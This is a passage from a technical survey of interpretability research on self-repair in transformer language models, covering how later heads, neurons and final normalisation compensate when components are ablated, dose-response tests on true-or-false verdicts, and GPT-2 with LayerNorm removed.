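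This correction still targets components that matter in the intact model. Finding dormant backups requires removing the main components first, as Gong and colleagues do. In eight models other than GPT-2, the heads their method selected made circuits more complete than the same number of randomly chosen heads did.

However, a search after removal doesn't always find a replacement circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how four models distinguish living things from objects. After the connections in each model's original circuit were removed, a second gradient-based search found no small circuit that could do the task. The paper notes that there could still be a backup spread over many connections, or one that a different search objective would reveal.

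## Attention heads on ordinary text: repair by rescaling and by neurons that stop opposing

The repair in GPT-2 small and Chinchilla 7B appeared on prompts written for a single task, and in Chinchilla 7B it followed the loss of a whole layer. Rushing and Nanda asked whether later components also make up for the loss of one attention head on ordinary text. They resample-ablated single heads in models of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, using up to a million tokens of The Pile, Pythia's training data. The loss of many heads was partly repaired, and some of the repair came from the final normalisation, which many analyses treat as a technicality.

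### Measuring repair on a single token

At each position, Rushing and Nanda took the logit of the token that actually came next in the text. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\mathrm{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DLA},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the value after the ablation minus the value before it, and DLA is the ablated head's own direct logit attribution at the original normalisation scale. (Their name for it is the "direct effect".) If nothing responded to the ablation, the two changes would be equal and the self-repair would be zero.

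Suppose a head has an attribution of 0.5. Its output on an unrelated text usually has an attribution near zero, so the ablation changes the attribution by about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Repair is negative for a head that lowers the correct token's logit, because ablating the head raises the logit by less than expected. For a head that raises the logit, a negative value means that ablation lowered the logit by more than the head's attribution, presumably because later components depended on the head's output. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and set it aside.

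They also centre the logits by subtracting the average over the vocabulary, which removes any shift common to all tokens. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) shows how much such a correction can matter. When components were missing from GPT-2, the target token's raw logit and its margin over other tokens changed in opposite directions in up to 45% of cases.

### Common, incomplete and erratic

In Pythia-1B, averaged over the million tokens, removing many of the heads did less damage than their attribution would suggest, even in the last layer. Most heads have a sizeable attribution on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens on which each head's attribution was highest. On these tokens too, later layers compensated for the removal of many heads in models of every size and family tested, though on average not completely.

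The results vary a great deal around these averages. For four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M, Rushing and Nanda plotted attribution against the change in the logit on 5,000 tokens. Two of the heads were repaired on average, but the amount varied widely between tokens. For the other two, attribution hardly predicted the change in the logit, although one of them often had a large attribution. On some tokens the repair exceeded the attribution, so removing a head that favoured the right token raised that token's logit.

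McGrath and colleagues had found a poor match between attribution and ablation in Chinchilla 7B. Rushing and Nanda suspected that removing whole layers was too drastic and that removing single heads would give more regular results, but it did not. A rule such as "later layers restore 70% of every late head's attribution" does not fit these data. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism, which Ahmad and colleagues dispute.

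### How dividing by a smaller number repairs a logit

Pythia models run the attention and MLP parts of each layer in parallel on the same residual stream, so neither receives the other's output. The output of a last-layer head therefore goes only to the final normalisation and the unembedding, and any repair must come from the normalisation scale.

Let $r$ be the final stream, $S$ its scale and $u$ the output direction of the right token. Leaving out the constant, the logit is $u \cdot r / S$. An ablation adds some vector $\delta$ to the stream and changes the scale to $S'$. The new logit is

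$$\frac{u \cdot (r + \delta)}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\frac{u \cdot r}{S} + \frac{u \cdot \delta}{S}\right) = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\mathrm{logit} + \Delta\mathrm{DLA}\right).$$

Subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DLA}.$$

Subtracting $\Delta\mathrm{DLA}$ as well gives the self-repair:

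$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\left(\mathrm{logit} + \Delta\mathrm{DLA}\right).$$

The second bracket is what the logit would be after the ablation if the scale stayed the same. Rescaling therefore magnifies whatever the other components have written, and it depends on the missing head's contribution only through the length of the stream.

A small example has three writes, $a = (3, 0)$, $c = (3, 0)$ and $b = (0, 8)$. The logit is the stream's dot product with the output direction $(1, 0)$, divided by the stream's length. The stream is $(6, 8)$ and its length is 10, so the logit is 0.6. The attributions are 0.3 each for $a$ and $c$, and 0 for $b$.

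| Change | Length | Logit | Change in logit | Change in attribution | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.6 | – | – | – |
| Remove $a$ | 8.54 | 0.351 | −0.249 | −0.3 | 0.051 |
| Replace $a$ with an equally long write at right angles to the rest | 9.06 | 0.331 | −0.269 | −0.3 | 0.031 |
| Remove $b$ | 6 | 1.0 | +0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The third row needs a third dimension, with $a$ becoming $(0, 0, 3)$. Removing $a$ lowers the logit by about 0.25 instead of 0.3, although no other write has changed. The error for $b$ is much larger. Its attribution is zero because it writes nothing in the output direction, but it lowers the logit by 0.4 by increasing the stream's norm. Some GPT-2 neurons seem to work in much the same way, as a later case describes.

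In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with VideoMamba, a video classifier that normalises its stream before classifying. After this normalisation, the logit depends on the stream's direction but not its length, so a write that only stretches the stream should get no credit, but a dot product gives it some. One remedy is to multiply each write by the gradient of the logit, which ignores changes along the stream. In the example, this gives $a$ and $c$ 0.192 each, and $b$ now correctly gets negative credit, −0.384.

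But these credits always add up to zero, because scaling every write by the same factor leaves the logit unchanged. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore average the gradient over the path that the stream takes as each block adds its write. This credits each write with the change in the logit when it is added, so the credits add up to the logit but depend on the order of the writes. If $c$ comes straight after $a$, it gets no credit because it only lengthens the stream, but if it comes after both $a$ and $b$, it gets 0.249. So in this example the credits can either add up to the logit or show what the logit is sensitive to, and averaging along the path gives the first kind.

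### How often the scale falls

If $h$ is a head's write and $q$ is the rest of the stream, removing $h$ shortens the stream whenever

$$2\,q \cdot h + \lVert h \rVert^2 > 0.$$

Zero ablation therefore shortens the residual stream unless the rest of the stream points fairly strongly against the head's output. Resample ablation substitutes another output, often of similar length, so the stream shortens mainly when the original was better aligned with the rest than the replacement is. Rushing and Nanda expect such alignment on the tokens they selected, because when a head pushes strongly towards the right token, other components probably do too.

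They measured the scale for one last-layer head of Pythia-160M, L11H2 (layer 11, head 2), which they picked because it shows the effect well. On the 2% of tokens where its attribution was highest, the scale fell on:

| Ablation | Share of tokens on which the scale fell |
|---|---|
| Resample | 90.66% |
| Mean | 98.75% |
| Zero | 100% |

Even a small fall from $S$ to $S'$ can matter. If $S/S'$ is 1.02 and two tokens' logits are 10 apart, rescaling alone adds about 0.2 to the difference. For comparison, an attribution of 1 is large for a head in many of these models.

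Zero ablation of another last-layer head in Pythia-160M raised the right token's logit on some tokens where the head's attribution was positive. The formula implies that zeroing a write raises a positive logit whenever the write's share of the logit is smaller than the fractional fall in the scale. Removing a last-layer head can shorten the stream by about 5%, so a head that supplies 3% of the logit would look harmful. For one last-layer head in GPT-2 small, zero ablation changed the scale far more than the other two methods did, but for another, all three changed it by similar amounts.

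### The 30% estimate

For heads in earlier layers, rescaling is only one of several possible sources of repair. Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in attribution of all later heads and MLP layers, and assigned the remaining repair to the final scale. They divided this remainder by the ablated head's attribution on each of the selected tokens and clipped the result to between 0 and 100%. The average was around 30% in many layers of most models.

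Rushing and Nanda present the 30% figure as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement, and this caution is justified. The averages were too extreme to interpret without the caps, because some of the attributions in the denominator were tiny, but the capped average can also mislead. If the fraction were 2 on 30% of tokens and −1 on the rest, the true average would be −10%, but the capped average would be 30%. They note that the figure could partly mean that rescaling outweighs the head's whole attribution on 30% of tokens. They also sometimes call it 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If repair restored 60% of an attribution, a contribution worth 30% of the attribution would be half of the repair.

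In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measure repair in logits instead of fractions, though on the name-completion task rather than ordinary text. They zero-ablated heads that attend to the right name and write towards it, and split the repair into three parts: reduced opposition from copy-suppression heads, changes in all other heads and MLP layers, and the final normalisation. With ten heads removed from GPT-2 XL, the repair was 0.97 logits. Copy-suppression heads supplied 0.32 and the other components 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. Normalisation never supplied more than 0.21, however many heads they removed, and beyond about 140 heads it made the loss slightly worse.

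They then compared six Pythia models after ablations that removed roughly the same attribution from each. The table has four of the six.

| Logits | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution removed | 0.797 | 0.795 | 0.888 | 0.851 |
| Repair by copy-suppression heads | 0.583 | −0.045 | 0.167 | 0.076 |
| Repair by other heads | 0.171 | 1.106 | 0.093 | 0.071 |
| Repair by MLP layers | −0.010 | −0.085 | 0.087 | 0.073 |
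| Repair by normalisation | 0.120 | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.049 |
| Loss that remained | −0.067 | −0.226 | 0.476 | 0.581 |

Across all six models, normalisation restored between 1% and 15% of the removed attribution, well below 30%. The two figures come from different tasks and kinds of ablation, and Gupta and colleagues average positive and negative values without capping them. Ahmad and colleagues also found that rescaling played a small role, accounting for at most 4.5% of the response they checked. The 30% is therefore best read as applying to late heads on the tokens where they matter most.

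The table also shows that repair shrinks as models grow. The two smallest models more than made up for the loss, but the 12-billion-parameter model restored only about a third of it.

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was a purposeful mechanism. Rescaling made them less sure, because it needs no spare component and follows from how an ablation changes the stream's length. They suggest that other kinds of repair may also be by-products of putting a model into states that did not occur in training. To limit this, they recommend freezing the scale (as Gong and colleagues did when searching for backup heads), using path patching, or avoiding zero ablation.

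Repair also occurs when a head is damaged but still produces a version of its usual output. Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M at a much lower precision, using a deliberately poor rounding method. The heads lost 1.70 logits of attribution, but the output fell by only 0.54.

### Neurons that stop opposing the head

In Chinchilla 7B, MLP layers that normally lowered the answer's logit lowered it less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and looked for the neurons responsible.

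An MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs, so each neuron has its own attribution before and after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda removed head L10H11 of Pythia-160M, whose output the last MLP layer receives as input, and kept the 2% of tokens on which that layer repaired the most. For each token, they picked the neuron whose attribution rose the most. In most cases, this neuron's attribution was negative in the ordinary run and less negative after the ablation.

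The researchers chose these neurons because they rose, so the rise itself proves nothing. Where the neurons started is more informative. Most of them initially pushed against the right token, whereas a dormant backup would start near zero and become positive. Part of this pattern could still come from the selection, because a neuron that starts low has more room to rise.

The last MLP layer as a whole nearly always raised the correct token's logit on these tokens, so its total attribution would not show that some of its neurons were lowering that logit.

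The largest changes occur in a few neurons. Rushing and Nanda removed one late head from each of four models, on the tokens where its attribution was highest. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, but the one that repaired the most made up for at least 10% of the head's attribution on more than 40% of these tokens. The repair from a few neurons often added up to nearly all of the layer's repair.

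A few neurons can match a layer's net repair even when many others also respond. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons in a layer barely changed, while the other 40% made small changes in both directions that largely cancelled out. In Pythia-410M, the 1,000 neurons that repaired the most, out of 4,096, accounted for only about half of the total absolute change.

The neurons also differ between prompts. Rushing and Nanda took the tokens where repair of L10H11 was strongest and listed the ten neurons that repaired the most on each. No neuron made the list on more than 16% of these tokens. They suggest that different neurons oppose different kinds of prediction, like the suppression neurons other researchers have found, each of which lowers the probability of a group of related tokens. This would make repair hard to predict from the head alone, because the neurons available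 to stop opposing it would depend on the text.

The number of attention heads that produce most of the response varies by model. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, one head supplied at least 90% of the positive response from other heads in Pythia-1B, while 34 heads were needed to supply that share in Pythia-12B. The net change in the 12B model's other heads was 0.07 logits, but holding those 34 at their original outputs raised the loss by 0.30. A small net response therefore doesn't show that the responding heads have little effect, since other heads may change in the opposite direction and later components also react to the responding heads.

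### Does each layer refine a provisional answer?

Rescaling and reduced opposition explain how a logit can recover, but not why a model would contain heads that take over an ablated head's job. Rushing and Nanda tentatively explain this with the iterative inference hypothesis, in which a later head can do a job that an ablated head left undone. Without ablation, the first head to do the job would also have to write something that keeps later heads from repeating it.

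To test whether a head's output can mark a job as done, Rushing and Nanda added a head's output to the stream from which the same head reads. The attribution of some heads then fell, as the hypothesis predicts. For example, L21H1 in GPT-2 Medium wrote less and less towards the right token as they added one, three and five times its output. Patrawala and colleagues found similar behaviour in neighbouring layers, where a layer opposed the previous layer's write more as that write grew. But Rushing and Nanda also found heads that wrote more when they read their own output, which the hypothesis doesn't predict, and others that did a mixture of both.

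The backup name movers in GPT-2 small also provide some support. On general text, they sometimes copy names even when the main name movers are intact, so they don't seem to act only as backups. They also copy names when given the main name movers' usual input, but this is weaker support. Rushing and Nanda point out that this test amounts to zero-ablating every head and MLP layer in between, so the heads were responding to a large disturbance.

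Experiments on whole layers show that models depend little on most single layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that removing any one layer other than the first made a model's predictions almost imperceptibly worse. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) reports that models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy when layers were deleted or neighbouring layers were swapped. If each layer needed the exact result of the one before, swapping them should do much more damage. Lad and colleagues still propose that layers do different kinds of work, in four stages that run from combining neighbouring tokens to sharpening the final prediction. They place the shift towards predicting the next token around the middle of the network.

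*Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) runs the same layers more than once, without further training, and interprets its results as consistent with refinement. The method needs an interpolation step to keep the repeated updates stable, so the layers can't keep improving a prediction on their own.

Evidence from Llama 3.1 70B is mixed. Csordás and colleagues multiplied the residual stream after each layer by the unembedding and found that, from about the middle of the network, the resulting predictions moved steadily towards the final one, as expected if layers refine the prediction. But skipping one layer in the second half hardly changed what later layers wrote, even though those layers mattered for the output. If each layer corrected the error left by earlier ones, skipping a layer should change what the next layers write. Their measure covers a layer's whole write, so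 it could miss a small change that matters for one token.

The prediction also sometimes overshoots its final value. In the four smaller Pythia models that Gupta and colleagues studied, the preference for the right name over the wrong one rose above its final level in the middle layers and then fell. In the two larger models, the preference was highest at the end. This could mean that smaller models rely more on late correction. If so, they would also have more opposition that could stop after an ablation. However, the overshoot disappeared from the averages when Gupta and colleagues compared the right name with the whole vocabulary instead of the wrong name.

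Circuits whose parts must work in a fixed order are the strongest evidence against a purely iterative account. In the name-completion circuit, the S-inhibition heads can steer the name movers only after earlier heads have found the repeated name. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some jobs may be too basic, or too complex, for a model to spread over several layers. Their informal impression that nothing repairs previous-token heads is weaker evidence, because their measure covers only the repair of direct logit attribution, and these heads work by changing where later heads attend.

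## A true-or-false verdict in four larger models: removing a signal by degrees

Replacing a component's whole write shows how later components respond to only one size of change, so a component that switches on when a write is missing can look the same as one that responds in proportion to how much is missing, as the toy functions for Chinchilla 7B illustrated. To tell the two apart, Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in one or two neurons by degrees and measured how later components responded at each step. They conclude that later components already oppose the signal in the ordinary run and that an ablation gives them less to oppose, so self-repair is not a reaction to damage.

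### The neurons that carry the verdict

The task is to judge whether a statement is true or false. Ahmad and colleagues took about 1,200 facts from a public collection and paired each with a false statement that differs only in the attribute, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs. They measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit of several spellings of the right verdict minus the same average for the wrong one.

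Much of the verdict depends on one MLP neuron in Llama and on two in each of the other models. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. In Llama, the margins on a true statement and its false partner add up to 7.78 on average. When the core neuron is given its value from the partner statement, the total falls to 3.67, a loss of 53%. In the other models the loss is 54% to 57%.

These percentages measure how much the margin falls when the core's signal is reversed. If the margin falls in proportion to the change, removing the signal lowers it by only half as much, a little over a quarter of the total.

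### Putting every ablation on one scale

Let $m$ be the midpoint between a neuron's values on the two statements of a pair, and $D$ its value on the partner minus its value on the statement that the model is judging. Setting the neuron to $v$ then gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{D}.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the run unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 gives the neuron its value from the opposite statement.

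Suppose a neuron's value is 2 on one statement and 6 on its partner. The midpoint is 4, and $D$ is 4 for the first statement and −4 for the second.

| Neuron set to | Dose on the first statement | Dose on its partner |
|---|---|---|
| Its own value (2 or 6) | +1 | +1 |
| The partner's value (6 or 2) | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | +2 | −2 |
| 5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Zero ablation doubles the signal on the first statement, because 0 is twice as far from the midpoint as 2 is. It reverses and doubles the signal on the partner. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 on both statements only if the dataset mean equals the midpoint, 4.

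Replacing a neuron's value with any constant gives the two statements in a pair opposite doses. This deletes the information that distinguishes the two statements, as Li and Janson argue every constant does, but it can strengthen or reverse the signal on a single statement. The dose is largest when the neuron's two values are close together, because the formula divides by their difference. Mean ablation of the core neurons gave doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. In resample ablation, a replacement from a statement with the same verdict gives a dose near +1, which is almost no change, and a replacement from a statement with the opposite verdict gives a dose near −1.

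### A response close to a straight line

Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later unit contributes to the verdict at each dose in three runs:

1. Run the partner statement with the core at the chosen dose, and save the unit's activation.
2. Run the original statement with the core at the same dose, and record the margin.
3. Repeat the second run with the saved activation in place of the unit's own. The fall in the margin is the unit's contribution.

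The core has the same dose in the second and third runs, so its own effect on the margin cancels out. The contribution is a total effect, not a direct logit attribution.

The units are mostly single MLP neurons, with some directions in the outputs of attention heads and one in the output of an MLP layer. Between doses of +1 and −1, the range the core neuron covers naturally, each unit's average contribution roughly follows

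$$E(\lambda) = b + g\lambda.$$

The term $b$ is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal. It comes from information that reaches the unit by other routes, and it can differ between true and false statements. The slope $g$ measures how the unit's contribution depends on the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call the unit a counterweight if $g$ is negative, because it works against that signal, and a relay if $g$ is positive, because it passes the signal on.

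Of 81 units downstream of a core, 68 had slopes that differed reliably from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Seven of the remaining 13 had slopes close to zero, and six narrowly missed the threshold. The table shows one counterweight from each model, with its contributions on a true statement and the false partner added together.

| Contribution to the verdict | Ordinary run (+1) | No signal (0, from the fitted line) | Reversed signal (−1) |
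|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 23 | −0.10 | −0.03 | +0.04 |
| Gemma, layer 38 | −2.14 | −0.44 | +1.09 |
| Qwen, layer 27 | −5.74 | −3.58 | −1.01 |
| Mistral, layer 31 | −1.52 | −0.79 | +0.07 |

Removing the signal makes these neurons oppose the right verdict less, but none of them supports it. When the core's signal is reversed, the core pushes towards the wrong verdict, so three of the neurons, which still oppose the core, push towards the right one. Qwen's neuron does so only at more extreme doses. Someone who looked only at the reversed run might think that the other three were compensating for the intervention.

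To test the lines, Ahmad and colleagues fitted them at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at +½ and −½ without refitting the lines. The median error was 9% of the range over which a unit's contribution varied. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model.

This shows that the response is smooth. It also bends slightly, since a quadratic curve through the same three fitted doses predicted the new measurements considerably better than a straight line. Allowing for the bend typically changed the slope by less than 3%. Beyond full reversal, most responses level off and the straight line no longer fits.

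The slopes are also related to the model's weights. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction the core writes in with the directions each later unit reads, using random units in the same layer as a baseline. Units better aligned with the core tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations from about 0.55 in Llama to 0.82 in Gemma. But alignment doesn't distinguish counterweights from relays, and it predicts the size of a unit's ordinary contribution about as well as it predicts the slope.

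### The name-completion heads again

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the name-completion circuit of GPT-2 small, where other researchers had already chosen the task and the components. The core was two of the three name movers, heads 9.6 and 9.9. Each pair of prompts was the same sentence with the two names swapped. Ten heads in the last two layers could respond. Seven of them had reliable slopes and nearly linear responses, and all seven were counterweights.

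Most of this result comes from head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, which has a slope of −0.89. The other six slopes lie between −0.018 and −0.127 and add up to less than half of that. Two of the documented backup name movers, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no measurable response, which adds to the earlier doubts about whether all the backups act as backups.

The later heads seem to receive the signal through their queries. Heads whose query weights were better aligned with the name movers' output had steeper slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.82, while the alignment of their key and value weights made no difference. This fits copy suppression, where the prediction already in the stream determines where head 10.7 attends.

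The other negative name mover, 11.10, had a curved response. When Ahmad and colleagues included head 10.7 in the core and set its dose too, the response became nearly straight and almost four times as steep. Apparently 11.10 had been responding to the name movers largely through 10.7. The slope relating two components therefore depends on which components between them are free to respond.

The count of seven is somewhat sensitive to how the slopes are estimated. With a different reference run, all ten heads had reliable slopes. When Ahmad and colleagues left the ordinary run out of the fit, two of the ten no longer had reliable slopes, but a head in layer 8 did, even though it comes before the name movers and so can't respond to them.

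### Released opposition or proportional repair

The straight lines are good evidence against a simple switch, at least for these units. A unit that stayed at its ordinary level until the signal fell below some threshold would give a flat stretch followed by a rise. But a straight line doesn't by itself show that a unit was opposing anything, because one can write the same line in two ways:

$$b + g\lambda = (b + g) + (-g)(1 - \lambda).$$

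The left side describes a constant coupling to whatever signal the core carries. The right side describes a unit that makes its ordinary contribution, $b + g$, and adds a repair proportional to the missing signal, $1 - \lambda$. The two descriptions agree at every dose, so measuring the line cannot distinguish them.

Which description is more natural depends on the sign of the unit's contribution in the ordinary run. If it is negative, as for the four neurons in the table, "released opposition" fits well. But several of the 52 counterweights support the right verdict in the ordinary run, and these look more like backups that were already active. For example, one direction in a Mistral attention head contributes 0.22 in the ordinary run and 0.39 when the core's signal is reversed, according to its fitted line.

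The backup name movers raise the same problem. As a group, they already write towards the right name in the ordinary run, and they write about three times as much towards it once the name movers are removed, so reduced opposition to that name can't explain the increase. One can still say that the name movers' output had been suppressing the backups, but that is a claim about what the backups would have written without it. Gong and colleagues found that removing more of the name movers produced a larger response from the backups. This fits a proportional response better than a single switch, although removing whole heads gives only a few data points.

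Ahmad and colleagues' account is still substantive because it claims that the same slope describes a unit's average response over the whole range of values the core neuron naturally takes. If so, these units need no special mechanism for detecting damage, and an ablation only exposes a dependence that also operates when the model reads ordinary text.

Gupta and colleagues tested what later heads respond to on the name-completion task in Pythia models. They took the heads that retrieve the right name and removed their output from the inputs of selected later heads, while every other component still received it. The copy-suppression heads then suppressed the right name less, as expected if they counteract the signal they receive. The backup heads' contribution hardly changed or fell slightly, although ablating the retrieval heads completely had raised it. The backup heads therefore seem to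 respond to changes elsewhere in the network. A series of nearly linear steps could still produce a straight line, but direct alignment of weights between two components wouldn't explain it.

Opposition from the known suppressors is also too small to explain all the repair. In GPT-2 XL, the copy-suppression heads lower the logit difference by 0.41 in the ordinary run. Even if they stopped entirely, more than half of the repair that Gupta and colleagues measured after removing ten retrieval heads would have to come from elsewhere. Some of the rest could come from reduced opposition by other heads or by MLP neurons, which Gupta and colleagues did not measure separately.

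### One law or several mechanisms

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. One source of the noise may be their use of resample ablation, which gave each token a different, unknown dose. If a later unit's response to the dose has slope $g$, random variation in the dose produces $|g|$ times as much variation in the response.

This may explain some of the variation between tokens, but the experiments on true and false statements don't show how much. Ahmad and colleagues tested their lines on averages over several hundred pairs of statements, and an average response can follow a straight line even if the responses to single prompts are erratic.

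A linear response also doesn't identify the mechanism that produced it. A head that changes where it attends and a neuron that reads the core directly can both respond in proportion to the signal. Any smooth function is nearly straight over a small enough range, and changing one or two neurons within their natural range is a much smaller intervention than removing an attention layer. Even standard ablations of a single head can go beyond the range where the response is linear. Mean ablation of name mover 9.6, for example, gave doses beyond ±1 on 40% of the prompt pairs.

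Rushing and Nanda identified rescaling by the final normalisation as one of the mechanisms, with a share of perhaps 30% on ordinary text. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that it explains at most 4.5% of the response in the three counterweights they checked, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. That maximum comes from a dose of −7, which is far outside the natural range. At −1, the share was at most 0.6%. Rescaling also can't turn opposition into support, because it multiplies every contribution by the same positive number.

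But these figures come from reversing a signal, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream, as deleting a head usually does. Ahmad and colleagues say their estimate doesn't apply to deletions, so it doesn't contradict the larger share.

The choice of units limits the result further. Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose output directions strongly promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" or "fake", in English or another language. This guards against picking units because they responded to the intervention, but it leaves out units that affect the verdict without directly promoting or suppressing such words. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the network. They also tested the larger models on only one task, at the single token position where the verdict appears.

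The selected units matter much more in some models than in others. With the core's signal reversed, setting Gemma's layer-38 counterweight to the partner's value removed 31% of the remaining margin on true statements. The same test on Llama's layer-23 counterweight removed 1.7%.

Ahmad and colleagues say that a unit would count against their account if it hardly responded to the core in the ordinary run and became active only after an ablation. Their experiments don't rule out such units in other settings. Finding one would require testing units regardless of the words they write, at doses large enough to match the ablations that first revealed self-repair.

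## Making the network more linear: GPT-2 without normalisation, and attribution graphs

Normalisation, attention and MLP layers make ablation and attribution disagree. Researchers can remove some of these nonlinear parts, or hold them fixed, and check how much closer the two measures come. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2.

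### Replacing the division with a constant

Everything in LayerNorm except the division by $\sigma(z)$ can be folded into neighbouring weights. Baroni and colleagues replaced that division with division by a fixed number $\bar\sigma$, the average normalisation scale over a batch of text:

$$\gamma \odot \frac{z - \mu(z)}{\bar\sigma} + \beta.$$

Making this change everywhere at once ruins the model, so they fine-tuned it on web text and removed one normalisation at a time, letting the loss settle after each removal. They started with the normalisations on the inputs to the MLP layers, then removed those on the inputs to the attention layers, and removed the final normalisation last. In each attention layer they treated the input to the queries and keys separately from the input to the values, so GPT-2 Small has 37 normalisations to remove. An extra training penalty kept the stream's length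 similar across token positions, so that one constant would work for all of them.

Fine-tuning alone lowers the loss on this kind of text, so the fair comparison is with a model that had the same fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorm.

| Loss on held-out web text (nats) | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without it | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.10 | 3.01 | 3.08 | 0.067 |
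| GPT-2 Medium | 2.81 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.66 | 2.62 | 2.64 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.56 | 2.48 | 2.51 | 0.025 |

Removing LayerNorm makes the models slightly worse, and longer fine-tuning didn't fix this. The new models can also fail badly on unfamiliar text. On The Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, although the median rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. A few sequences caused nearly all of the increase, because the model was extremely confident in wrong predictions on them. When Baroni and colleagues dropped sequences with tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning text, the model's average loss fell to 2.40.

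The models' internal activations also differ. In GPT-2 Medium, the residual stream at the first token grows to a length of about 3,600, nearly ten times its length at other positions. Without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500. Baroni and colleagues therefore advise caution in using the new models as stand-ins for the originals.

### When attribution measures the direct effect exactly

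Direct logit attribution keeps the normalisation scale from the ordinary run, while the direct effect lets the scale change when a write is removed. To measure the gap, Baroni and colleagues computed both for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 passages of 512 tokens, using the logit of the token that came next. They divided the average absolute gap by the average size of the direct effect:

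| GPT-2 Small | Gap between attribution and direct effect |
|---|---|
| Original | 49% |
| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 58% |
| Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | 0% |

The zero follows from the algebra, because when a sum is divided by a constant, removing one write removes exactly that write's term. The 49% is more informative because it measures the error in a common approximation. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 30% to 66%.

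It also applies to raw logits. Rescaling changes every logit in proportion to its size, so it can shift the logits of two rival tokens by similar amounts. Suppose the right token's logit is 20.4, of which a head contributes 0.4, and a rival's is 18, with no contribution from the head. If removing the head lowers the scale by 1%, the right token's logit becomes $20/0.99 = 20.20$, so it falls by only half the attribution. The rival's logit rises to 18.18, so the logit difference falls by 0.38, from 2.4 to 2.02, which is close to the attribution of 0.4. The error for logit differences may therefore be much smaller than 49%.

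Even with an exact direct effect, attribution can predict ordinary ablation poorly, because removing a head from the new GPT-2 changes the input to every later attention and MLP layer. Those layers can depend on the head's output, erase it or compensate for its loss. Self-repair by rescaling is no longer possible, and the direct and indirect effects now add up exactly to the total, but finding the indirect effect still takes another run. Attribution is guaranteed to match the total effect of zero ablation only for the last MLP layer and its neurons, which have no later layer to influence.

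### Neurons that act only through the scale

Some neurons in GPT-2's last MLP layer have large output weights but change all the logits by about the same amount. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, and direct logit attribution on a logit difference gives these neurons scores near zero. Researchers call them confidence neurons or entropy neurons, and Baroni and colleagues use the definition from Stolfo and colleagues (2024).

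A neuron like this can still make the model less confident by increasing the norm of the residual stream, because the final normalisation then shrinks the gaps between logits. If the logit difference between two tokens is 5 and the neuron raises that norm by 10%, the difference falls to 4.55, and the odds between the tokens fall from 148 to 94.

Baroni and colleagues found the same three leading confidence neurons in all three versions of GPT-2 Medium and mean-ablated each one. In the original model, every ablation raised the loss. The effect was much smaller in the control, which was fine-tuned with LayerNorm, and disappeared in the version without LayerNorm. This supports the explanation, because these neurons can't affect the probabilities when a constant replaces the scale. But the smaller effect in the control shows that fine-tuning alone had weakened these neurons, so removing LayerNorm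 doesn't account for the whole change.

The models without LayerNorm are also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Losing the confidence neurons would make the model more confident, but Baroni and colleagues think the increase is too large for that to be the only cause.

### Estimating ablations from gradients

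Attribution patching, the fast method that Kramár and colleagues improved, estimates total effects from gradients instead of running each ablation. It needs only an ordinary run, a run on the prompt that supplies the replacement values, and one backward pass to compute the gradients.

The gradient includes every route through later layers, so the method covers indirect effects that direct logit attribution leaves out. It assumes that the gradient at the starting point holds for the whole change, so it would be exact in a linear network but is generally only approximate in a real one.

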